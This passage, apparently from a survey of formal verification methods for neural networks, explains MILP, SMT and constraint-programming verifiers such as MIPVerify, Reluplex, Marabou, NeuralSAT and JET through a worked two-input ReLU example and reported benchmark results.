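Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each technique by removing one at a time. The test network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image. Using linear programs for every bound, without interval arithmetic first, raised this to 7.8 seconds. Calculating the bounds over all possible images, instead of only the allowed changes to one image, raised it to 58 seconds, plus an initial hour of preparation. Replacing the separate l and u with a single constant M raised it to 4,598 seconds, about 1,300 times the original. Most of that time was spent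 calculating bounds, presumably because the looser encoding also weakened the linear programs for later layers. The version with symmetric bounds that Bunel and colleagues tested on ACAS Xu used the same looser encoding.

#### Finding the smallest perturbation

MIPVerify can also solve the smallest-perturbation problem directly, as a single MILP in which the changed image x′ is a variable. To measure its distance from the original image x by the largest change to any pixel, MIPVerify adds a variable t with the constraints

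t ≥ x′_j − x_j and t ≥ x_j − x′_j for every pixel j

and minimises t. The sum of the absolute changes needs one such variable per pixel. Ordinary straight-line distance makes the objective quadratic, which Gurobi can also handle.

On small MNIST networks, MIPVerify found exact minimum distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The Reluplex times came from an earlier publication, so differences in hardware may account for some of the speedup. The exact distances also showed that, when distance meant the largest pixel change, the best distance incomplete verifiers of the time could certify was less than half the true minimum.

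#### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main experiments measured adversarial error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as they are or after some allowed change. Attacks give a lower bound on this share, and proofs of robustness give an upper bound. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Allowed change per pixel | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, average | Error found by attack | Error established by MIPVerify | Average time |
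|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, trained to be provable | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, same layout, trained on attacks | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 136 s |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 15 s |

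The first row gives the first exact adversarial error computed for an MNIST classifier under this kind of change. MIPVerify found either a proof or a counterexample for every test image in about ten hours on eight processors. For over 95% of the images, the solver never had to branch.

The number of unstable neurons predicted difficulty much better than the total number. The first two networks have the same layout, but the second has more than four times as many unstable neurons and took almost 40 times as long. The network with only 500 ReLUs was the slowest of the five, and the solver ran out of time on 16% of its images. An earlier incomplete verifier designed alongside that network had already found proofs for 372 of those images.

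The largest network was easy to verify because its training had made nearly all its neurons stable. But it mislabelled 73% of unmodified test images, so MIPVerify proved robustness for only about 22% of the test set.

The attack missed counterexamples on every network. On a version of the first network trained and tested with changes of up to 0.4, it found errors on 39% of images, while the exact figure was 49%. Attacks can therefore miss a large share of violations even in networks that, unlike the SoundnessBench networks described earlier, were not built to hide them.

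Engineers can also make a network easier to verify by removing small weights. Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero in the 500-ReLU network. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the proved upper limit on adversarial error fell from 31% to 18%.

### Stronger formulations and their cost

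The triangle is the tightest relaxation of a ReLU if we know only the range of its input z. But z is normally a weighted sum, and the big-M encoding ignores which values went into it. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows how much looser this can make the relaxation.

Neuron a in the running example illustrates their argument. At the input (2, −2), s = 0, so the actual output is a = 0. The triangle with M = 4 allows any a up to (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The tightest possible relaxation allows only a = 0 there, because (2, −2) is a corner of the input square and that relaxation is exact at corners.

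Anderson and colleagues give a set of constraints that achieves this tightest relaxation for a single neuron. Suppose the neuron's inputs satisfy L_i ≤ x_i ≤ U_i, its weights w_i are positive and its added constant is c. For every subset I of the inputs, there is one constraint:

v ≤ Σ_{i in I} w_i(x_i − L_i(1 − d)) + (c + Σ_{i not in I} w_i·U_i)·d

For a negative weight, L_i and U_i swap places. Neuron a has two inputs and so four subsets:

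| Subset I | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Empty | a ≤ 4d |
| x1 and x2 | a ≤ x1 + x2 + 4(1 − d) |
| x1 only | a ≤ x1 + 2 |
| x2 only | a ≤ x2 + 2 |

The first two are the big-M constraints. The last one gives a ≤ 0 at (2, −2), which removes the false outputs there.

A neuron with n inputs has 2^n of these constraints, far too many to write down when the input is an image. The solver can instead start with the big-M encoding and add constraints only when its current solution violates them. Finding the most violated constraint takes time proportional to n, because each input contributes one of two terms to the right-hand side and the solver can choose the smaller term for each input separately.

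An older alternative gets the same tightness by giving each neuron its own copy of its inputs, but this makes the problem much larger. The hidden layers of one ACAS Xu network would need 13,055 continuous variables instead of 305.

Anderson and colleagues compared the formulations on 100 queries about an MNIST network with 692 ReLUs, with a limit of 30 minutes per query. Big-M with Gurobi's own cutting planes averaged 1,233 seconds and timed out on 79 queries. The version with copied inputs averaged 890 seconds, and big-M with the new constraints averaged 174. Without cutting planes, every query timed out. On a second network, trained to keep its weights small, the new constraints reduced the average from 435 seconds to 9. In that network, 73% of the neurons were stable, compared with 28% in the first.

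A tight formulation of each neuron does not make the whole network's relaxation tight, however, because errors still build up from layer to layer.

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022) extended the method to staircase functions in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*. In a staircase function, all the pieces that aren't flat have the same slope. Examples include ReLU and the step functions in networks that round their values to save memory. Finding a violated constraint takes slightly longer than for ReLU because the method has to sort the inputs. The encoding allows both values where the function jumps, so its proofs remain valid, but a counterexample found exactly there could be false.

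The stronger formulation improved only modestly on big-M for MNIST networks with two layers of 256 neurons. In the most favourable setting, its relaxation alone verified 44 of 150 images, compared with 33 for big-M, and took 1.4 seconds per image instead of 1.1. In many other settings the two differed by one image or none. When Anh-Nguyen and Huchette ran the solver to get exact answers, both formulations finished within the two- or three-minute limit in only one of six settings. The stronger formulation left smaller average gaps in the other five, but each average covered only ten images.

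### Where MILP is still useful

Encoding a whole network as one MILP is practical when few neurons are unstable, but it quickly becomes too slow as their number grows. Liao and colleagues tried it on an MNIST network that had only 500 ReLUs and had not been trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, the full MILP proved robustness for 40% of images and took 6,100 seconds on average. Attacks had found counterexamples for only about 10%, so half remained undecided. The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN also proved 40%, in about a sixth of the time.

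Verification can be slow because of the time spent at each node as well as the size of the tree. Each node requires solving a linear program covering the network, and Bunel and colleagues note that the time this takes can grow substantially with network size.

Liao and colleagues therefore use MILP only on the queries that a brief run of α,β-CROWN, a faster method, leaves unresolved. For these queries, their verifier goes through the network layer by layer, solving a small MILP to bound each neuron. Each MILP uses binary variables for only a few important ReLUs and keeps the triangle relaxation for the rest. To choose these ReLUs, the verifier first solves the problem using only the triangle relaxation, then estimates from the solution how much encoding each ReLU exactly would improve the bound. This method needs about one-sixth as many binary variables as an earlier selection rule to reach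 the same accuracy.

On six difficult networks, α,β-CROWN left 20% to 58% of images undecided even with 2,000 seconds per image. The combined method left 8% to 15% undecided and took an average of 46 to about 420 seconds per image. The largest of these networks had just over 2 million parameters.

*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) also reduces the number of binary variables, using the fact that a ReLU in the last hidden layer affects the output only through its weight. If the weight is positive and the solver is minimising the output, it will make v as small as possible, so the constraints v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z are enough and the neuron needs no binary variable. If the weight is negative, the neuron needs one for minimising but not for maximising. Calculating both the minimum and maximum output therefore takes half as many binary variables for that layer. In the running example both weights are −1,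 so finding the lowest y takes two binary variables and finding the highest takes none.

Xu and colleagues prove that earlier layers allow no such saving, assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. Their verifier works around this by treating each layer in turn as the last one while it calculates bounds. They report that, in the best cases, the new encoding alone reduced solving time by 34% compared with standard MILP, and the full verifier took 58% less time than MIPVerify and 67% less than β-CROWN, a GPU-based branch-and-bound verifier. The number of binary variables still grows with the number of unstable neurons, so even half as many can be far too many for a large network.

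## Satisfiability modulo theories

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) treats each neuron's phase as a statement that is either true or false, whereas a MILP solver relaxes it to a number between 0 and 1. A logical search chooses phases, and a separate program, the theory solver, checks whether the resulting arithmetic constraints can all hold together. For ReLU networks the theory is linear arithmetic, so the theory solver can use linear programming.

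### Phases, conflicts and learned clauses

Leofante and colleagues describe the standard loop. The SMT solver replaces each arithmetic condition with a true-or-false variable and passes the resulting formula to a SAT solver, which searches for values that make it true. The theory solver then checks whether the matching arithmetic conditions are consistent. If they are not, it returns an explanation, a set of conditions that cannot all hold. The SMT solver adds a learned clause that rules out that combination and searches again. It returns "sat" when the theory solver accepts a complete assignment, and "unsat" when no remaining assignment satisfies the formula.

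Most solvers check for conflicts after each guess instead of waiting for a complete assignment. In the running example, s = x1 + x2 lies between −4 and 4, a = max(s, 0), b = max(−s, 0) and y = −a − b. A counterexample needs y ≤ −5. Suppose the theory solver uses interval arithmetic:

1. With no phases chosen, the intervals give y ≥ −8, so there is no conflict yet.
2. The search guesses that a is active. Then s ≥ 0, so b must be inactive and equal to 0. Since a is at most 4, y is at least −4, which contradicts y ≤ −5.
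3. The only guess behind this conflict was a's phase, so the solver learns the clause "a is inactive".
4. Now s ≤ 0 and a = 0. Since b is at most 4, y is again at least −4. This conflict depends on no guess, so the answer is "unsat" and the property holds.

In principle, any SMT solver for linear arithmetic can verify a ReLU network if the user encodes each ReLU as either active or inactive. Katz and colleagues tested this approach on two ACAS Xu networks, using eight simple queries that all had solutions and a limit of four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of the queries, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. The MILP solver Gurobi solved three, each in about a second, but timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight in between 2 and 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to slow exact arithmetic and a lack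 of direct support for ReLUs.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex adds the ReLU to the theory, so the theory solver can often avoid choosing a phase. It gives each neuron one variable for its input and another for its output. Every variable always has a value, but these values may temporarily violate ReLU or linear constraints. Reluplex repairs violated linear constraints with the simplex method, then repairs a violated ReLU by changing its input or output, which may violate a linear constraint again.

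Bunel and colleagues trace the first steps on the running example:

| Step | x1 | x2 | Input to a | a | Input to b | b | y | Still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≤ −5 |
| Simplex repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −5 | Both ReLUs |
| Repair ReLU b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −5 | ReLU a, and the input to b, which should be −x1 − x2 |
| Simplex repair | −2 | −2 | −4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −5 | ReLU a, which should output 0 |

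If Reluplex now sets a to 0, y rises to −4 and violates y ≤ −5. Since b is already at its upper limit of 4, simplex can only restore the constraint by raising a again. The linear constraints alone have a solution even though no counterexample exists, so the repairs could continue forever.

Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits it into its two phases when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Splitting the ReLU a settles the example, because both phases contradict y ≤ −5.

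When a solution exists, repairs alone can be enough to find it. Katz and colleagues give the example of a two-neuron network whose output always equals its input. If the query is for an input between 0 and 1 with an output of at least 0.5, Reluplex finds 0.5 without splitting.

It also tightens bounds as it works. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed the phases of all the others.

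### Planet: choose phases directly

Planet, which Ehlers published in the same year as Reluplex, uses a SAT solver to choose phases one at a time and a linear program to check whether each partial choice is still possible. According to Bunel and colleagues, Planet has no rule for deciding which neurons to try first and returns a counterexample only after it has chosen every phase. Reluplex instead repairs assignments, so it can find a counterexample while many phases are still undecided.

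Planet has the better relaxation. It uses the triangle relaxation for undecided neurons, while Reluplex limits a neuron's output only by its upper bound. In the running example, Reluplex's constraints allow a = b = 4 and so y = −8. Planet's give y ≥ −4, which proves the property before the search starts. (Bunel and colleagues print this bound as −3, which must be a mistake, because the network outputs −4 at (2, 2).)

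### Reluplex on ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu results made Reluplex well known. Katz and colleagues reported these total times for their ten properties:

| Property | Result | Total time, excluding timeouts | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | Fails for 35 networks, holds for 1 | 23 hours | 372,903 |
| 3 | Holds for 42 networks | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
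| 4 | Holds for 42 networks | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| 5 | Holds for 1 network | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6 | Holds for 1 network | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| 7 | Timed out on 1 network | – | – |
| 8 | Fails for 1 network | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9 | Holds for 1 network | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| 10 | Holds for 1 network | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

The completed queries took about ten days in total. Difficulty varied widely between networks with the same layout. Checking property 3 took 11 minutes per network on average, while checking property 6 took two days on one network.

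The two failures had different causes. Property 8 requires the network to repeat the previous advisory or report "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, confirming a mismatch with the original table that had also appeared in simulations. Katz and colleagues said retraining would address it. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Its counterexamples turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so the fault was in the property.

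### Marabou 2.0

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. The version described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) still splits on ReLUs, but it replaces Reluplex's one-at-a-time repairs with DeepSoI, a procedure that tries to reduce the total violation of all the ReLUs at once. If the total reaches zero, it has found a counterexample.

We can measure the violation in the Reluplex table by adding up how far each neuron's output is from its correct value. After the first simplex repair, a is 1 and b is 4 when both should be 0, so the total is 5. In the last row only a is wrong, and the total is 1. The total can't fall below 1, because y ≤ −5 requires a + b to be at least 5, while the correct outputs never add up to more than 4. When DeepSoI gets stuck at a total above zero, Marabou splits on the neuron it estimates has the largest effect on the total.

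Marabou 2.0 also propagates bounds through the whole network each time the search reaches a new state. The original Reluplex derived bounds from individual equations, without using the network's layer structure. Marabou can also pass the whole query to Gurobi as a MILP. Its developers added this option because the two solvers tend to do well on different problems.

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries, using one processor core and a one-hour limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. They were still adding full clause learning, so it did not contribute to these gains.

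### NeuralSAT

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Reluplex and Planet moved so much of the case-splitting into the theory that they lost most of the benefit of clause learning. Both solvers did analyse conflicts. For example, if Reluplex had made eight nested splits and found that the fifth caused a contradiction, it could undo the last three immediately. But Katz and colleagues left more advanced conflict analysis to future work.

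Duong and colleagues built NeuralSAT around DPLL(T), the architecture of most modern SMT solvers. The letters DPLL stand for the authors of a logical search algorithm from the early 1960s, and T stands for the theory. NeuralSAT represents each neuron's phase with a true-or-false variable and repeats these steps:

1. **Propagate.** If the current choices leave only one way to satisfy a clause, set that phase.
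2. **Deduce.** Use a linear program to check the constraints from the phases chosen so far. If they are consistent, use bound propagation to enclose the output. If the bounds rule out a violation, there is a conflict. Otherwise, fix any neuron whose bounds now allow only one phase.
3. **Decide.** If there is no conflict, choose a phase for another neuron, preferring neurons whose split should improve the output bounds most.
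4. **Learn and backtrack.** After a conflict, add a clause and return to an earlier decision.

The bounds in step 2 let NeuralSAT discard a branch while most of its neurons are still undecided. NeuralSAT also restarts if the search runs too long, for example after 300 nodes or 50 seconds. It discards its decisions, keeps the clauses it has learned and tries the neurons in a different order. Duong and colleagues point out that restarting would help a verifier little without clause learning, since it would keep nothing from the earlier search.

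Their example of clause learning uses five phases, v1 to v5, and four clauses:

- If v1 is true, v2 is true.
- If v1 is true, v3 or v5 is true.
- If v2 is true, v4 is true.
- v3 and v4 are not both true.

Suppose the solver made v5 false in its third decision and v1 true in its sixth. The first three clauses then force v2, v3 and v4 to be true, which violates the last clause. Tracing these steps backwards shows that setting v1 to true and v5 to false was enough to cause the conflict. The solver learns a new clause, which requires v1 to be false or v5 to be true. It then returns to the third decision, dropping the fourth and fifth, which had nothing to do with the conflict. v5 is still false there, so the new clause makes v1 false without another decision. The same thing happens in every later branch where v5 is false.

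Clause learning and restarts together helped NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems on a single difficult benchmark.

In *NeuralSAT* (2025), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer reported broader measurements from running the 2024 competition's benchmarks on their own machine, with a limit of 500 seconds per query. The benchmarks included 340 networks, the largest with 68 million parameters.

| Verifier | Properties proved | Properties refuted |
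|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, tuned for each benchmark | 1,298 | 982 |
| NeuralSAT, 2025 version | 1,296 | 981 |
| NeuralSAT, 2024 version | 1,201 | 973 |
| α,β-CROWN, default settings | 892 | 954 |

NeuralSAT used the same settings on all benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN's developers had tuned about ten parameters on average to suit different ones. Both versions of NeuralSAT and the tuned α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries.

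These results don't show how much clause learning contributed, because NeuralSAT also runs attacks before it starts proving anything, splits the input region instead of the neurons when a network has few inputs, and does much of its work on a GPU. The improvement over the 2024 version came mainly from using looser bounds to save memory on networks with many outputs and from trying a MILP solver first on small networks.

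### Is this branch and bound under another name?

Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and Planet are both special cases of branch and bound. Choosing a phase is branching. Showing that the relaxed constraints have no solution corresponds to finding a lower bound above zero, and finding a valid assignment that violates the property corresponds to finding an upper bound at or below zero. Duong and colleagues likewise describe NeuralSAT as using DPLL(T) to do branch and bound.

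The equivalence covers the search tree and the relaxation, which account for much of a verifier's speed. Each family can therefore use a better relaxation or splitting rule from the other. For example, NeuralSAT uses the same library as α,β-CROWN for bound propagation.

Plain branch and bound does not include clause learning, so a fact derived in one branch applies only to that branch's descendants. Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 can never both be active in a counterexample, but the solver splits on ten other neurons first. It could have up to 1,024 open subproblems and might have to find the same conflict in each one. With clause learning, the solver finds the conflict once and records it as a clause. In every subproblem, setting neuron 1 to active then forces neuron 2 to be inactive.

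Conflict clauses help only if they are short. A clause that lists every decision on the current path excludes only that path, which the solver has already ruled out. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) obtain shorter clauses by working backwards from the proof of each conflict. Their verifier combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a modern SAT solver.

In the running example, the network requires y + a + b = 0. If a is active, the upper bounds are y ≤ −5, a ≤ 4 and b ≤ 0, so the sum is at most −1 and cannot be 0. The bound on y comes from the query and the bound on a from the input ranges. Only the bound on b depends on a decision, namely that a is active. The solver therefore learns the clause "a is inactive", even if it had already chosen the phases of many other neurons. The same analysis can supply proofs that a separate program checks.

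Clause learning itself takes time, because the solver must analyse conflicts and manage a growing set of clauses. *DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) learns and manages clauses asynchronously to reduce this time, and reports significant speedups in most of its tests on ACAS Xu and MNIST.

A branch-and-bound solver can also learn clauses. In a MILP encoding, where binary variables d1 and d2 represent the phases of neurons 1 and 2, the clause "neurons 1 and 2 are not both active" becomes d1 + d2 ≤ 1. The claim therefore holds for the basic search but not for clause learning, which early SMT verifiers used only partly and Marabou 2.0 did not yet fully support.

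### Finding a minimum with an SMT solver

SMT solvers are well suited to feasibility questions because the violation, such as y ≤ −5, is one of the constraints the theory solver uses to find conflicts.

Repeated queries can narrow down the minimum, as in the binary search described earlier. Katz and colleagues used this approach to estimate how far an input could change before an ACAS Xu network changed its advisory. For one input, proving that the advisory stayed the same took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1. They also tested a radius of 0.075, and the query at 0.1 took more than twice as long as the other four combined.

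A solver can reuse some of its work between queries. Every input with y ≤ −6 also has y ≤ −5, so clauses learned for y ≤ −5 remain valid if the threshold falls to −6, but they may be wrong if it rises. With a threshold of −3.9, for example, the learned clause "a is inactive" would exclude the real counterexample (2, 2). Binary search moves the threshold both ways, so the solver can't always keep its learned clauses.

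Optimization modulo theories avoids this by only lowering the threshold. The solver finds any valid assignment, minimises y with that assignment's phases fixed, and then searches for a lower y. In the running example, it might first find an input with a active and b inactive. A linear program then gives −4 as the lowest y for those phases. The solver adds y < −4, finds a conflict for each phase of a, and returns "unsat", which proves that the minimum is exactly −4.

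A larger network may need many such rounds, and the last one must prove that no lower output exists. If the solver stops early, the lowest network output it has found is an upper bound on the minimum, but it may have no useful lower bound. Optimization modulo theories therefore lets an SMT solver optimize, but without the steadily improving bounds of branch and bound.

### Richer properties and other theories

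An SMT solver accepts any combination of constraints that its theories cover, so users can describe much more than one network's inputs and outputs. Wu and colleagues report several uses of Marabou that depend on this.

Researchers used Marabou to check whether a robot controlled by a neural network could return to an earlier state and repeat the same movements forever. They made k copies of the controller, linked them with equations for the robot's movement, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops where gradient-based searches found none, and such loops also occurred in the real world.

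Researchers also used Marabou to check Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on computing clusters. They wanted to verify that users cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved this for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined, but found violations for some.

A bound on a single output can express these questions only if someone first builds the copies and connections into a larger network. SMT has no such advantage for ordinary combinations of "and" and "or" on the outputs, since a few extra layers can reduce them to one number. Its advantage in other cases is also shrinking, because VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users describe several linked networks to any verifier that supports it.

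SMT can also handle activations that are not piecewise linear. In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) verified networks with sigmoid activations. The solver iSAT splits the ranges of variables and uses each constraint to remove impossible values. Grundt and colleagues added a rule that uses the range of a sigmoid's input to narrow the range of its output, and vice versa. The rule was at least as fast in every test as building the sigmoid from iSAT's existing operations, and clearly faster than enclosing the curve in boxes.

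iSAT often returns only a "candidate solution", a small range for each variable that may or may not contain a real counterexample, so someone has to examine it further. An "unsat" answer needs no further examination, because iSAT rounds its ranges outwards and so never discards a real solution.

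## Constraint programming and models with discrete parts

Constraint programming (CP) solvers are built around removing impossible values from each variable's range, an operation iSAT also uses. CP suits problems whose variables take only a few separate values, such as scheduling, but it also works on continuous ranges and therefore on ReLU networks.

### Domains, propagators and search

A constraint programming model gives each variable a domain, the set of values it can still take, and lists the constraints the variables must satisfy. Each constraint has a propagator, a procedure that removes values that cannot satisfy the constraint. For x = y + z, the propagator computes a range for x from the ranges of y and z, a range for y from x − z, and a range for z from x − y. It then intersects each range with the variable's old domain. A propagator must never enlarge a domain or remove a value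 that appears in a solution.

The solver runs the propagators repeatedly, because each smaller domain may let another constraint remove more values. If a domain becomes empty, the problem has no solution. If the propagators can't remove any more values and the problem is still undecided, the solver splits a domain in two and continues with each half.

A MILP solver solves a linear relaxation of all the constraints together. CP has no such relaxation by default, and its propagators share information only through the variables' domains. This makes each step fast, but a simple contradiction can take many steps to find. Suppose p and q both lie between 0 and 1, with p ≥ q + 0.001 and q ≥ p. A linear programming solver adds the two constraints and gets 0 ≥ 0.001, which is impossible. The propagators move the ends of the ranges by only 0.001 at a time, so they need hundreds of rounds to reach the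 same conclusion.

An SMT solver handles phases separately from arithmetic, whereas a CP solver treats phases, pixel values and real numbers all as variables with domains. Basic CP search does not learn clauses, but many modern CP solvers do.

CP answers feasibility questions directly. It can find a minimum by repeatedly lowering the threshold, as in optimization modulo theories.

### Pruning from the output back to the input

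In the running example, s = x1 + x2 lies between −4 and 4, a = max(s, 0), b = max(−s, 0) and y = −a − b. A violation needs y ≤ −5, which means a + b ≥ 5. Propagation then gives:

| Step | Constraint | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + b ≥ 5, with b ≤ 4 | a ≥ 1 |
| 2 | a = max(s, 0), with a ≥ 1 | s ≥ 1 |
| 3 | b = max(−s, 0), with s ≥ 1 | b = 0 |
| 4 | a + b ≥ 5, with b = 0 | a ≥ 5 |

Since a is at most 4, its domain is now empty and the property holds. The solver proved this without splitting a domain or guessing a phase, whereas forward interval arithmetic needed four pieces and the interval-based SMT search had to guess whether a was active.

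The difference comes from the violation constraint. Without it, the solver can derive only that y lies between −8 and 0, which doesn't restrict a or b any further. Minimisation also benefits from backward pruning if the solver uses an objective cutoff, a constraint that y must be lower than the best value found so far. If the solver has already found the output −4 at (2, 2), it can require y < −4, and the same four steps then prove that −4 is the minimum.

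Backward pruning is weaker in wide networks. Suppose the output is minus the sum of 100 neurons, each between 0 and 4, and a violation requires that sum to be at least t. The other 99 neurons can contribute up to 396, so each neuron must be at least t − 396. This bound rules out nothing unless t is above 396, close to the maximum of 400 that interval arithmetic allows. In larger networks, a solver usually has to split domains before the output constraint has much effect.

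### A continuous CP solver for ReLU networks

Tsao and Talbot presented JET, a constraint programming solver that runs on a GPU, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* at a workshop in July 2026. They point out that most bound-propagation methods only pass bounds forward, so they don't use the violation constraint, though some GPU verifiers now use it to shrink the input region.

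JET stores every variable as an interval and uses the constraint v = max(z, 0) directly, so it doesn't need the binary variables or big-M constants of a MILP encoding. The same approach works for curved activations such as the sigmoid if someone supplies a propagator for them.

A computer cannot store most decimals exactly, including 0.1, so JET rounds its intervals outwards, as iSAT does.

JET splits only the network's inputs, because they determine everything else. It repeats these steps:

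1. Run the propagators on the current box of inputs, and discard the box if any domain becomes empty.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the midpoint of the box. If the output violates the property, return "sat".
3. If the box is still wider than 10^−6, cut its widest side in half and add both halves to the search.
4. If the box is narrower than that, set it aside as unknown.

If the search ends with no boxes set aside, the answer is "unsat". Otherwise it is "unknown", and the user can try again with a smaller minimum width.

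Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them. In the running example, each input has a range of 4, and it takes 22 halvings to narrow that range below 10^−6. Two inputs could therefore produce up to 2^44 boxes, and every further input multiplies that maximum by 2^22. Propagation has to discard large boxes early for the search to finish.

Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine queries from a 2025 competition benchmark, each about a network with one hidden layer, with a five-minute limit. They turned off the attacks that other verifiers run first. JET found two counterexamples and timed out on the other seven queries, so it proved no properties. NeuralSAT settled eight of the nine, and Marabou found six counterexamples. Two other verifiers gave wrong answers. JET gave none, but it had few chances to because it answered only two queries.

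They suggest that the timeouts occur because intervals do not record how neurons depend on each other and because JET breaks each constraint into pieces with at most three variables. A neuron that adds up 100 weighted inputs becomes a chain of roughly 200 small constraints, and the intervals can lose precision at each one.

This is very little evidence on whether CP or MILP is better for ordinary ReLU networks. NeuralSAT partly relies on a MILP solver, but it also learns clauses and propagates linear bounds, so we can't tell from its result how much MILP contributes. Tsao and Talbot tested Gurobi separately, but they were checking its accuracy on a system of trigonometric equations rather than a network. A fair test would run both kinds of solver on the same few hundred networks, with the same attacks and time limits. Until someone runs one, the case for using CP on these networks rests on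 its careful rounding and simple models, not on speed.

### Binarized neurons as counting constraints

Logical search and propagation have worked much better on binarized networks, in which every neuron outputs 0 or 1 and every weight is −1 or 1. Some versions also allow a weight of 0, which removes the connection. These networks need little memory and power, so engineers use them on small devices.

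A binarized neuron outputs 1 when

Σ w_j x_j + c ≥ 0

and 0 otherwise. Each input x_j is 0 or 1. If w_j is −1, we can replace −x_j with (1 − x_j) − 1, where 1 − x_j is simply "not x_j". If m of the weights are negative, the condition becomes

(number of true terms) ≥ m − c

where a term is x_j for a positive weight and "not x_j" for a negative one. The left side is a whole number, so we can round the right side up without changing the result. The neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when at least k of its terms are true. This is called a cardinality constraint.

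For example, suppose a neuron outputs 1 when x1 − x2 + x3 − 0.5 ≥ 0. One weight is negative, so the number of true terms among "x1", "not x2" and "x3" must be at least 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which rounds up to 2.

Most binarized networks also apply batch normalization, which rescales each sum using real-valued constants from training. This rescaling only moves the threshold or reverses the inequality. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a neuron with two inputs, a bias and four normalization constants. After rounding, the neuron computes "x1 or not x2".

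The constraint has simple propagation rules in both directions. For a neuron with n terms and threshold k:

- If k terms are true, the output is 1.
- If n − k + 1 terms are false, the output is 0.
- If the output is 1 and n − k terms are false, all the other terms are true.
- If the output is 0 and k − 1 terms are true, all the other terms are false.

In the three-input example, suppose the output is 0 and x1 is 1. One term is already true, so "not x2" and "x3" must both be false, which gives x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. A solver needs only two running totals per neuron to apply these rules, one for the true terms and one for the undecided terms.

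### Four ways to give the constraint to a solver

An ordinary SAT solver accepts only clauses, so the encoding must express the counting in that form. A common method, the sequential counter, adds a variable r(i, j) that is true when at least j of the first i terms are true. That is the case if at least j of the first i − 1 terms are true, or if at least j − 1 of them are true and term i is also true. For a neuron with n terms and a threshold of k, the encoding needs roughly n × k extra variables, or about 20,000 for 200 terms and a threshold of 100.

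**Pseudo-Boolean constraints.** These are linear inequalities over variables that equal 0 or 1. If N is the number of true terms and y is the output, two are enough:

N ≥ k·y and N ≤ k − 1 + (n − k + 1)·y

A pseudo-Boolean solver searches over true and false like a SAT solver, but reasons with the inequalities directly.

An integer-programming solver can use the same two inequalities, but their linear relaxation can be loose. For example, a neuron with 100 terms and a threshold of 50 must output 0 when 49 terms are true, but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 0.98.

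**Native constraints.** Some SAT solvers store the cardinality constraint itself and apply the four propagation rules to it. This combines CP's propagators with SAT's clause learning.

#### Clauses against integer programming

Narodytska and colleagues compared clauses with integer programming on networks with four hidden layers of 100 or 200 neurons. They used MNIST and two harder versions, one with rotated digits and one with photographs behind the digits. They took 200 images from each of the three datasets and allowed changes of up to 1, 3 or 5 brightness levels per pixel, which gave 1,800 queries with a limit of 300 seconds each.

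The integer-programming solver SCIP settled 1,173 queries, and the SAT solver Glucose settled 1,528. A third method, also based on SAT, settled 1,559. This method splits the network after the first block of layers. One solver finds an output that the first block could produce, and another checks whether the remaining layers could turn it into a wrong label. If they could not, the second solver identifies which of the output's bits were enough to rule out a wrong label, and the first solver avoids every output that shares those bits.

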